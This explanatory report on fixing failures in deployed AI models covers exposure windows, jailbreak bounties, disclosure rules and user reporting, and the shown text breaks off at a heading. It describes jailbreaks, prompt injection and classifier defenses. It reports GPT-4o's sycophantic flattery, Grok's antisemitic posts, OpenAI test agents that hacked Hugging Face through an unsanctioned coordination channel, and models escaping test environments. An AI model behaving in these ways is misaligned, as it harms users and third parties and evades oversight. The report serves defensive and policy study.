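# Reactive Reporting and Proactive Prevention for Failures in Deployed AI Models

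## How deployed models fail and what makes a correction fast enough

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use, whether in a chat application or in software that other firms have built on it. Developers test these models before release, but some harmful behavior gets through. In reactive correction, the developer fixes a failure after a user, a researcher or its own staff notice it. Proactive correction blocks failures before they reach anyone, through testing before release or filters that screen requests as they arrive. The large developers do both. How much they can safely leave to reactive correction depends partly on how quickly they can fix a failure and partly on how much damage one failure can do.

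### The layers of a deployed system

The "model" that users interact with is several pieces of software supported by staff, and a developer can change some of these parts much faster than others.

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, are the slowest thing to change because new weights require new training and another round of tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Restoring earlier weights is faster. When OpenAI withdrew one of those updates, the rollback took about 24 hours, mostly because engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch.

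The system prompt is a block of standing instructions in ordinary language that the developer places ahead of every conversation. The developer can change it by editing text, without changing the weights. In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer told users the company reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. But a prompt only steers the model. OpenAI edited its system prompt to soften the effects of the bad GPT‑4o update and still had to replace the model.

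Safeguard classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes protections meant to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, gives unusually specific timings for updating classifiers. Staff can produce a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but putting it into production sometimes takes days more. The company plans for such an adjustment to take 1 to 10 days, and for an attack that requires a new kind of defense to take weeks to months to address. Carefully revising what a classifier should block is also slow. In 2026, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the biology classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model so that more harmless questions would get through.

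Account enforcement acts on users instead of changing the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. A human reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. A ban can take effect at once, but it doesn't fix the flaw, so other users can still exploit it.

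The last layer is the later review of logs. Nobody is waiting for an answer at this stage, so a developer can run larger and slower classifiers than during a conversation, or have people read the difficult cases. Human review handles ambiguity better, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of current practice from the industry's own safety body, describes it as inherently slow and hard to scale. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one such search, Anthropic went back through more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests. A review like this cannot undo anything it finds, but it can show the developer which of the faster layers to change.

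### Kinds of failure

Deliberate misuse is the kind of failure that developers have prepared for most. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry about the universal kind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a mild case, in which researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic classed this as minor because weaker models already on the market could do the same. Unlike other failures, misuse involves a person who searches for ways past the safeguards, shares them, and tries again when one is blocked.

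Other failures occur without an attacker and reach ordinary users who are not looking for them. The GPT‑4o update of April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. OpenAI's early explanation was that several training changes, each of which looked good alone, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes when users had not prompted it to. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a software update had brought back old instructions. Because the fault lay in those instructions, there was nothing to fix in the weights.

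Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other systems, can also take actions that nobody intended. These actions can do harm without a human first reading an answer and deciding to act on it. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not in public use, but the victim was a real company. METR is an outside evaluator that OpenAI let onto its premises, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a message board no one had sanctioned. In its own forensic analysis, which The Decoder reported, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute.

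### Where reactive and proactive correction overlap

Reactive and proactive correction overlap in practice, because a report of one failure can become training data for blocking the next. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) show how this works for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They take one successful attack and have a language model write many imitations of it, each aimed at a different harmful request. They then train a classifier on the imitations together with harmless queries. The classifier responds to the first attack and also guards against similar ones, including some that no one has tried yet.

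Developers now routinely work this way. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and accepted more false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) in everyday coding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for agents that the company built after its own models had reached outside systems during tests. When a model tries to break out of its test environment, this classifier stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

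Developers can also revise a preventive measure after release. The biology classifier on Fable 5 began as a deliberately broad block, which let Anthropic release the model weeks or months sooner than it otherwise could have. Anthropic then loosened the block. When judging speed, it therefore seems more useful to ask whether a block was in place before the first harmful output of a given type than whether the mechanism is labeled reactive or proactive.

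### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from when a flaw can first be used to when a fix reaches all users. It has five stages:

- detection, when someone first notices the failure;
- reporting, when word of it reaches people at the developer who can act (this stage nearly vanishes if the developer's own monitoring made the discovery);
- triage, when staff reproduce the failure and decide how urgent it is;
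- repair, when they build and test a change;
- rollout, when the change reaches every product and every user.

Published timings mostly cover repair, but detecting a failure and deciding to act often take longer. OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and user feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday that the behavior was unacceptable. They changed the system prompt late that night and started the rollback on Monday. Some users had the faulty version for about five days, and more than half of that time passed before OpenAI changed anything. Before launch, a few of the company's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements looked good.

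Grok's faulty instructions were live for 16 hours. xAI's staff noticed the replies the next morning and then had to run experiments to find out which lines were responsible. Finding those lines took longer than deleting them, and the company switched the bot off in the meantime. Detection was slower in the Hugging Face case. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took a week or more after its agents first misbehaved to work out that they were behind the attack. By then, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

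Rolling out a fix can add further delay. When Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, Anthropic restored it first on its own products and promised only to restore it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as soon as possible. That delay exposed nobody, because the company had suspended the model for all users three days after release, under a US export-control order. Suspending a model ends the exposure before a fix exists. If people are still using the model when a patch goes out, each product stays exposed until it receives the patch.

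Jailbreaks pose a further difficulty because the window usually opens before anyone can know it. A technique that works on launch day is available from then on, even if the first report comes a month later. Peng and colleagues therefore make timely identification the first condition for rapid response. They think it is more likely when most of the people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of the malicious ones.

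### A formula for the harm done in the window

A simple formula shows what a shorter window buys. Let r be the number of attempts per day to get a harmful output, q the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce one), and W the number of days exposed. The number of harmful outputs is then

H = r × q × W.

If no one is trying to cause a failure, r is the number of ordinary requests in which it could occur, and q is the share of those requests in which it does.

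Most harmful outputs lead to nothing much. Suppose that each has a small chance p of leading to one grave outcome, such as a serious attack, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself H times, which for small p is very close to exp(−pH). The chance of at least one grave outcome is therefore

1 − exp(−pH).

In this example with invented numbers, people make 2,000 attempts a day with a jailbreak that works 60 percent of the time, and one harmful output in 10,000 leads to a grave outcome (r = 2,000, q = 0.6, p = 0.0001). The developer might close the flaw in 19 days or in 2. It might also have had a classifier in place from the first day that blocks 95 percent of the harmful outputs the jailbreak would otherwise produce.

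| Invented scenario | Harmful outputs | Chance of at least one grave outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 19-day window, no classifier | 22,800 | 90% |
| 2-day window, no classifier | 2,400 | 21% |
| 19-day window, classifier from day one | 1,140 | 11% |
| 2-day window, classifier from day one | 120 | about 1% |

Because H is a product, speed and blocking are interchangeable in it. The 95 percent classifier lowers H as much as cutting the 19 days to about 23 hours would. The developer could in principle reach the bottom row's 1 percent through speed alone, but it would have to close the whole window in roughly two hours. By Anthropic's timings, building and evaluating a new classifier takes about that long, which leaves no time for noticing the problem or for rollout.

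### Harm that accumulates and harm that one success can cause

Whether a two-day response is good enough depends on which column of the table matters. If each harmful output does a small and roughly equal amount of damage, total damage is roughly proportional to H. Halving the window then halves the damage, and responding even faster continues to reduce it. This is probably true of much spam, abuse and bad advice.

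When the concern is a single grave outcome, the benefit of a faster correction is much less proportional to the time saved. Halving the 19-day window in the example lowers the chance of that outcome only from 90 percent to 68 percent, because the first several days already provide many opportunities for it to occur. Once it has occurred, a patch does nothing for the people it harmed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on rapid response alone, the method they propose, may be inadequate where a single malicious output can directly cause substantial harm.

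A good deal then turns on how much help an attacker needs. Clymer and colleagues use a fuller relative of the formula above, in which the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of misuse attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The model treats safeguards as extra time, because an attacker who has to work around them gets the same answers later, and some give up first. It counts only projects of more than two weeks as attempts. In a simulation with example values, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. The risk takes three months to pass the acceptable threshold, because people who have just gained a capable assistant still have most of their project ahead of them, so a developer that corrects the problem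 within one month acts in time. Clymer and colleagues note that the one-month figure is arbitrary, and that a correction that slow would come too late if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem.

Anthropic's 2025 case for its weapons safeguards also depends on how long misuse takes. The company expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could still mean 37 to 73 days a year. It found this tolerable because it assumed that an amateur weapon-maker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that keeps getting fixed is of limited use. It conceded that its assurance is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. Someone who can collect a workable plan in one afternoon and carry it out offline loses nothing when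 the jailbreak stops working the next morning. This is perhaps the weakest part of the argument for reactive correction, since Anthropic does not claim a confident view on how likely that case is.

Unsought failures can cause grave harm as well as small harms that accumulate slowly. Sycophantic answers mostly do little harm, but OpenAI listed mental health and risky behavior among its concerns, and the number of answers is enormous. If only one faulty answer in 100 million led to a grave outcome (another invented rate), 500 million such answers would make at least one almost certain. Reactive correction is hardest with agents. If an agent takes five actions a minute and a person reads the alert after half an hour, the agent has already taken 150 more actions, any of which may be irreversible.

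### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds r and q constant, but both can change. Attempts rise once a technique is public. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in July 2026, counts discoverability and ease of use toward severity because they determine how quickly other people can adopt a jailbreak. Suppose that in the invented example someone posts the technique online after ten days and attempts triple. The 19-day total rises from 22,800 harmful outputs to 44,400, with nearly three-quarters of them in the last nine days. A defender would therefore prevent far more harmful outputs by blocking the technique for a day after publication than for a day before it. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues also assumes that releasing a jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts.

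The success rate q changes because attackers adapt. A patch seldom reduces q to zero, and people who notice the patch will try variants of the old jailbreak altered to get past it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a rapid-response system works may design attacks around its peculiarities. W is then better treated as a series of intervals, each beginning when someone finds the next variant that works.

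The value of p is the least certain. No one has measured it for the gravest harms, and Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that confident numerical estimates of catastrophic risk are not currently feasible. It is also wrong to treat outputs as independent when a project needs many answers in sequence, because the first few may be worthless without the rest. The added risk also depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist with no AI assistant at all. By that measure, the Amazon technique added very little risk, because it drew nothing from Fable 5 that other models would not also provide.

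## Bug bounties and jailbreak disclosure programs

A bug bounty program pays outsiders to report flaws. For a deployed AI model, it can shorten the early stages of the exposure window, because a researcher who finds a jailbreak knows where to send it and has a reason to. But most AI companies' bounties do not accept jailbreaks. Among the large developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic pay for them, and both require researchers to apply first and keep their findings secret.

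### Which flaws the programs accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. Companies that mentioned a type of AI flaw were more likely to accept reports of it if it resembled an ordinary security vulnerability. All nine that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it, as did nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an outsider copies a company's model, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

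The most common reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws were that the flaws had no demonstrable impact, that the model was behaving as expected, and that nobody could reproduce the result reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it and that complete prevention may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for a program meant to protect customers from one another, but it is less convincing when a jailbreak could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, because the people at risk are not in the conversation.

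OpenAI makes a similar distinction. On March 25, OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public, alongside an older bounty for conventional security holes. The new program pays mainly for failures of agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may pay case by case for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

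OpenAI requires a reported prompt injection to work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes this threshold as far too high, since an attacker may need only one success. Even an attack that works one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, and an attacker can place the same text in front of many agents. But a company that accepted every unrepeatable result would spend staff time on reports it could not confirm.

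Other large developers exclude jailbreaks altogether. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft among the flaws Google accepted, and describes Meta's bounties as limited to privacy and security issues. The June post gives Google's maximum reward for an AI flaw as $20,000. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that Google DeepMind and Meta still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026. They found the same at xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which directs reports about model behavior to an email address.

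### Who may take part and what they can earn

OpenAI has paid for biology jailbreaks through separate contests. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made its model answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several different prompts. Five weeks later, OpenAI (2025) opened a similar contest for GPT‑5 and gave applicants three weeks to apply. The GPT‑5.5 contest in April 2026 used five questions instead of ten.

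In July 2026, OpenAI turned the contests into a continuing private program and raised the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

Anthropic's rewards have risen similarly. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. According to the June post, the maximum was $25,000 in a contest that ran for about a week in May 2025, and is now $35,000. Participants in the current bounty try to make the model answer a fixed set of harmful biology questions. They too must apply or be invited, show relevant experience and sign an NDA.

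After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak there without an NDA, but that Anthropic pays nothing.

| Program | Open to | Accepts | Top reward | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
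| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Agent failures, data leaks, ban evasion; no jailbreaks | $7,500 | Ongoing since March 2026 | No terms in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Vetted applicants | Universal biology jailbreaks | $50,000 | Ongoing since July 2026 | NDA |
| Anthropic universal jailbreak bounty | Vetted applicants and invitees | Universal biology jailbreaks | $35,000 | Running in June 2026 | NDA, even after a fix |
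| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Since July 2026 | Allowed once timing is agreed |

Duration matters because people keep looking for jailbreaks after a contest closes. A researcher who found a universal jailbreak of GPT‑5 the month after its contest ended would have had to wait for another contest or report it without a reward. OpenAI's continuing program removes this problem for biology, but only for people it has accepted and models it lists. Testing of GPT‑5.5 under the program ended on July 27, 2026.

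### What the programs have paid

The clearest payout figures come from a contest that Anthropic held from February 3 to 10, 2025, on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers took part in more than 300,000 chat interactions, and four teams shared $55,000. The contest produced several successful attacks in a week at a modest cost to the company, but it did not test a model in everyday use.

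The figures for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty are much smaller and harder to interpret. For *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn looked at the program's page on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, a few days after the launch. OpenAI had rewarded two reports, with an average payment of $500, and offered up to $7,500. The June post listed six rewarded reports in total and an average payment of $250, the program's minimum, over the previous three months. Both averages can be right if the two early payments were made before that three-month period. In that case, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total.

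The post treats the six rewards as a sign of a slow program, partly because it dates the launch to July 2025. OpenAI's announcement puts the launch in March 2026. The earlier date may come from the first biology contest, which opened for applications in July 2025. Six rewards in about three months is less striking than six in nearly a year, but it is still low compared with the 417 that Quinn found for OpenAI's older security bounty.

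According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it may also be that few researchers knew about the program or that OpenAI judged reports strictly. Telling which is right from the number of rewards would also require knowing how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected the others.

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for conventional ones, nine generally paid more, and four paid less. However, these prices mostly apply to flaws that a security team would recognize, so they are weak evidence of how much companies value jailbreaks.

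### Who judges a report

In each of these programs, the developer decides whether a report succeeds. A universal jailbreak must get the model to answer all five questions, and someone has to judge whether each answer is accurate and detailed enough to count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties cannot see the grading rubric. OpenAI also has discretion over whether to pay for partial success.

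Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to rate reported flaws as less severe than they are, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. He reports that even so, companies dispute the severity of its findings and set the timetable for fixes themselves. His account gives only one side of those disputes, but it does show that access to the right staff does not remove the problem.

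There is a reasonable case for keeping part of a rubric private. A full grading key for questions about weapons would have to describe correct answers, and participants could tailor attacks to known questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for criteria clear enough for a specialist to tell whether a finding qualifies, and for the option to appeal to an independent expert. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is a step toward such criteria, but the company still does the grading.

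### What a researcher may publish

The strongest complaint in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay is about non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms for its universal jailbreak bounty prohibit participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones," outside the program without express consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires secrecy about all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, neither restriction expires when the developer fixes the flaw.

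Bounty platforms make it easy for companies to impose nondisclosure terms. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* let a company switch off disclosure for its program. Researchers then need the company's permission to publish anything they have submitted, including reports the company has rejected, and may not publish if it doesn't reply to their request.

Anthropic's public security bounty is more permissive. In its May 2026 terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The terms set no deadline for that confirmation. When its own staff find flaws in other companies' software, Anthropic generally aims to share the details after 30 or 45 days, or sooner if a patch comes out.

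The main reply to the complaint is that secrecy protects the public until the flaw is fixed, since jailbreak attempts increase once a technique is public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy that continues after the fix, which they think protects the company's reputation more than anyone's safety.

Some secrecy still seems justified after a fix, because variants of the attack may still work and the same technique may succeed on another developer's unpatched model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a remedy that partly addresses these risks. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The NDA would also let them inform governments and the developers of other affected models. This would give attackers little new information and would end the situation in which a researcher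 who knows that several products are vulnerable may be free to warn only one company.

The reason for such different rules in biology and cybersecurity is less clear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's openness on cyber jailbreaks to outside pressure to show a credible process after the Fable 5 suspension. Another possible reason is that publishing software flaws has long helped defenders repair their own systems, whereas far fewer people could repair anything after learning how to extract weapons instructions from a model. That might justify tighter limits on the technical details, but it would not explain a permanent ban on mentioning that the flaw existed.

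### Reports from outside the bounties

A researcher who isn't in a bounty program, or who refuses to sign an NDA, has fewer options. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and someone at xAI may have read the message. But a researcher who gets no further response can't tell whether to wait, write again or warn someone else.

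Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that people outside the bounties have no safe way to report a jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to a developer. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for Anthropic. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models from the security program but invites people to email jailbreaks with enough detail for staff to reproduce them. The public bounty terms contain a similar invitation. In those terms, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks, which the terms place out of scope. An outsider can therefore email Anthropic about a jailbreak, but would receive no reward and have only uncertain legal protection.

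Google has a different defense, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The company considers disclosure programs unsuitable because fixing such flaws takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, which is the idea behind the rapid-response method of Peng and colleagues. Anthropic's quick classifier for the Amazon technique also supports their argument.

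The two sides are partly talking about different things. Google is probably right that no single report will lead to a model that nobody can jailbreak, but a report of one dangerous technique can still be useful because a developer can block that technique while the longer work continues. Even if bounties are a poor way to pay for such work, Google could provide a monitored channel where researchers can describe a method in full.

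Legal risk may be another reason for silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of known dangers could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company might therefore prefer not to acknowledge an unsolicited report. This incentive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence or any other particular case.

Poor reporting channels can also lead researchers to disclose jailbreaks in riskier ways. Some already post them on social media, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on a black market. By that reasoning, Anthropic's unpaid cyber program is open to everyone but gives the people Anthropic worries about most little reason to use it.

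### Legal protection for researchers

Looking for a jailbreak usually means asking a model for things that the developer's rules forbid, so a researcher who reports one is admitting to a breach and could lose an account or face legal action. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. One of the 34 people who wrote a 2025 proposal for outside flaw reporting describes safe harbor as central to the proposal in an essay for Bugcrowd.

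Piao and colleagues found safe-harbor clauses in 67 percent of policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18 percent of those that did not. The higher figure may overstate protection for jailbreak researchers, since a clause may cover only the testing that a policy allows. In its public bounty terms, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against research that follows the policy, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Jailbreaks fall outside the program's scope, so a person testing for weapons instructions does not have the fairly reliable protection that a person testing for stolen passwords has.

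A more useful promise would explicitly cover jailbreak testing and specify what researchers must do with any dangerous answers they obtain. It would also need to cover account bans, because a researcher who loses access to a model cannot check whether a fix works.

### Getting one report to every affected developer

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may well work on another's, so reporting it to one company often leaves other companies' users exposed. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* made an early case for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them.

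The main existing arrangement is a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. A May 2026 brief from the forum lists the members as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security work, such as improving safeguards or preparing tests. The forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies.

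Sharing jailbreaks could help considerably, because a developer can train its own classifiers on another's collection. But xAI was not a member, and the forum has not published how many jailbreaks the companies shared or how soon after discovering them. The forum acknowledges in its brief that companies become reluctant to share when they fear regulators, lawsuits or losing an advantage over competitors. Outside researchers also cannot tell whether a report to one member has reached the others.

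*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and finds little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most identified the model only by name, although developers said they also needed to know the version and whether the person had used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

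Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source form that prepares one report for many recipients. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the system redirects to the authorities because possessing it can be a crime.
2. The form asks further questions that depend on those answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.
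3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other computer systems can read, and suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive it.
4. The reporter chooses the recipients, or downloads the report and sends it personally. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

When the system was released on July 1, 2026, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organizations. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They also acknowledge that it cannot settle researchers' liability and that researchers still need safe harbor.

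One of its planned routes leads to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped researchers and companies coordinate fixes for software flaws since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists would review a report, look for the same weakness in other products and arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They could also issue a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a software flaw. This coordination would be especially useful when many firms have built products on one model, because the person reporting the weakness may not know which firms they are.

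### Security flaws and behavioral flaws

Rules borrowed from software security do not suit every failure of an AI model. Transluce, a nonprofit AI evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, widely regarded as undesirable and feasible to fix in a specific way, and malicious people must be able to exploit it to cause concrete harm soon. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify. Behavioral flaws include sycophancy, manipulation, deception and poor responses to people in mental distress.

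For security vulnerabilities, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. For behavioral flaws, it decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether temporary secrecy would help or harm the public.

Publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed gives attackers a tool, whereas they gain very little from learning that a model flatters people and encourages rash decisions. Users can act on that information straight away by becoming more cautious or choosing another product. If an outside evaluator had noticed the sycophantic GPT‑4o update on its first day, a confidential notice with a 60-day deadline would have kept a useful warning from hundreds of millions of people.

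The boundary is not always clear, however. Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a fix is feasible. If Google is right that jailbreaks need long-term work, some of them would not qualify, and the usual reason for giving a developer time would disappear, even though publishing them would still be dangerous. An exception lets Transluce withhold details likely to do more harm than good, especially where nobody can patch the system. A second exception lets it skip advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbor or have retaliated against researchers, which gives companies a practical reason to offer safe harbor.

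### A clearinghouse and the missing figures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modeled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had verified, and outside specialists would help grade them against a common rubric. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give developers a limited time to fix the problem, and then help researchers publish and receive credit. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how often researchers found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

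Such an organization's store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, a danger that Longpre and colleagues raise about any central collection of flaws. Developers that fund the rewards might expect to influence the grading. The organization could do little about a company that refuses to respond, although publishing the refusal might put some pressure on the company.

The rewards a developer offers are poor evidence of whether reporting works, because they don't show how many valid jailbreaks it received or what it did about them. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026, its announcement did not mention whether anyone had won the earlier contests. Judging speed would require the dates on which a researcher reported each jailbreak, the developer confirmed it and a fix reached all users. It would also help to know how often the developer's own monitoring had already found the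 technique, and whether attackers were using it before the report arrived.

Time-to-fix could mislead if developers calculated it themselves. A company could achieve an excellent average by dismissing difficult reports as out of scope and quickly fixing the easy ones. An outside grader would therefore need to measure from the time each report arrives, and keep counting if the developer rejects a finding that independent specialists consider valid.

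## User flags, company monitoring and incident reports

Bounty programs depend on a few experts who look for flaws. Most people who come across a harmful output are ordinary users, and some outputs go to people or computer systems that cannot tell anything is wrong. Developers learn of these failures from feedback buttons, complaint forms, public criticism and their own logs. Governments have also begun to require reports of the most serious incidents, but a duty to report only helps once somebody has noticed the failure.

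### Feedback buttons and complaint forms

Google relies on thumbs-down buttons in its products instead of a disclosure program for jailbreaks. A user can press thumbs-down on a single answer and label it offensive or unsafe, or report that the model took a harmful action. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, Google sent no acknowledgment and offered no way to track whether anyone had acted. Users can also fill in a legal complaint form explaining why an answer is unlawful in their country, but Google warns on the form that submitting it does not guarantee any action.

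Neither option has a field for describing a method. This is a serious gap for jailbreaks, because to block a technique, staff need to know what the user did and whether it works on other requests. If Google stores the conversation with the flag, staff may be able to work out what the user did. But a researcher who had made the same technique work on 50 requests would have to flag all 50 answers and hope that someone connected them.

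Barton-Cooper and Gleave tested the buttons as a way to report dangerous findings about weapons, a use Google probably did not design them for. Their test does not show that Google ignores flags, because a company can count every thumbs-down without replying to any. For ordinary complaints about rude or useless answers, counting may be enough.

A bigger problem is that the people who see the worst outputs often wanted them, and so will not report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, to help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Those members would presumably flag a response only if the model had refused to help.

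People also fail to flag answers that please or mislead them. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant has no obvious reason to complain, and someone who believes a false medical claim will not know that anything is wrong. Training on user ratings can make such failures worse. OpenAI concluded that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the sycophancy of its GPT‑4o update, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

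### What a count of flags can detect

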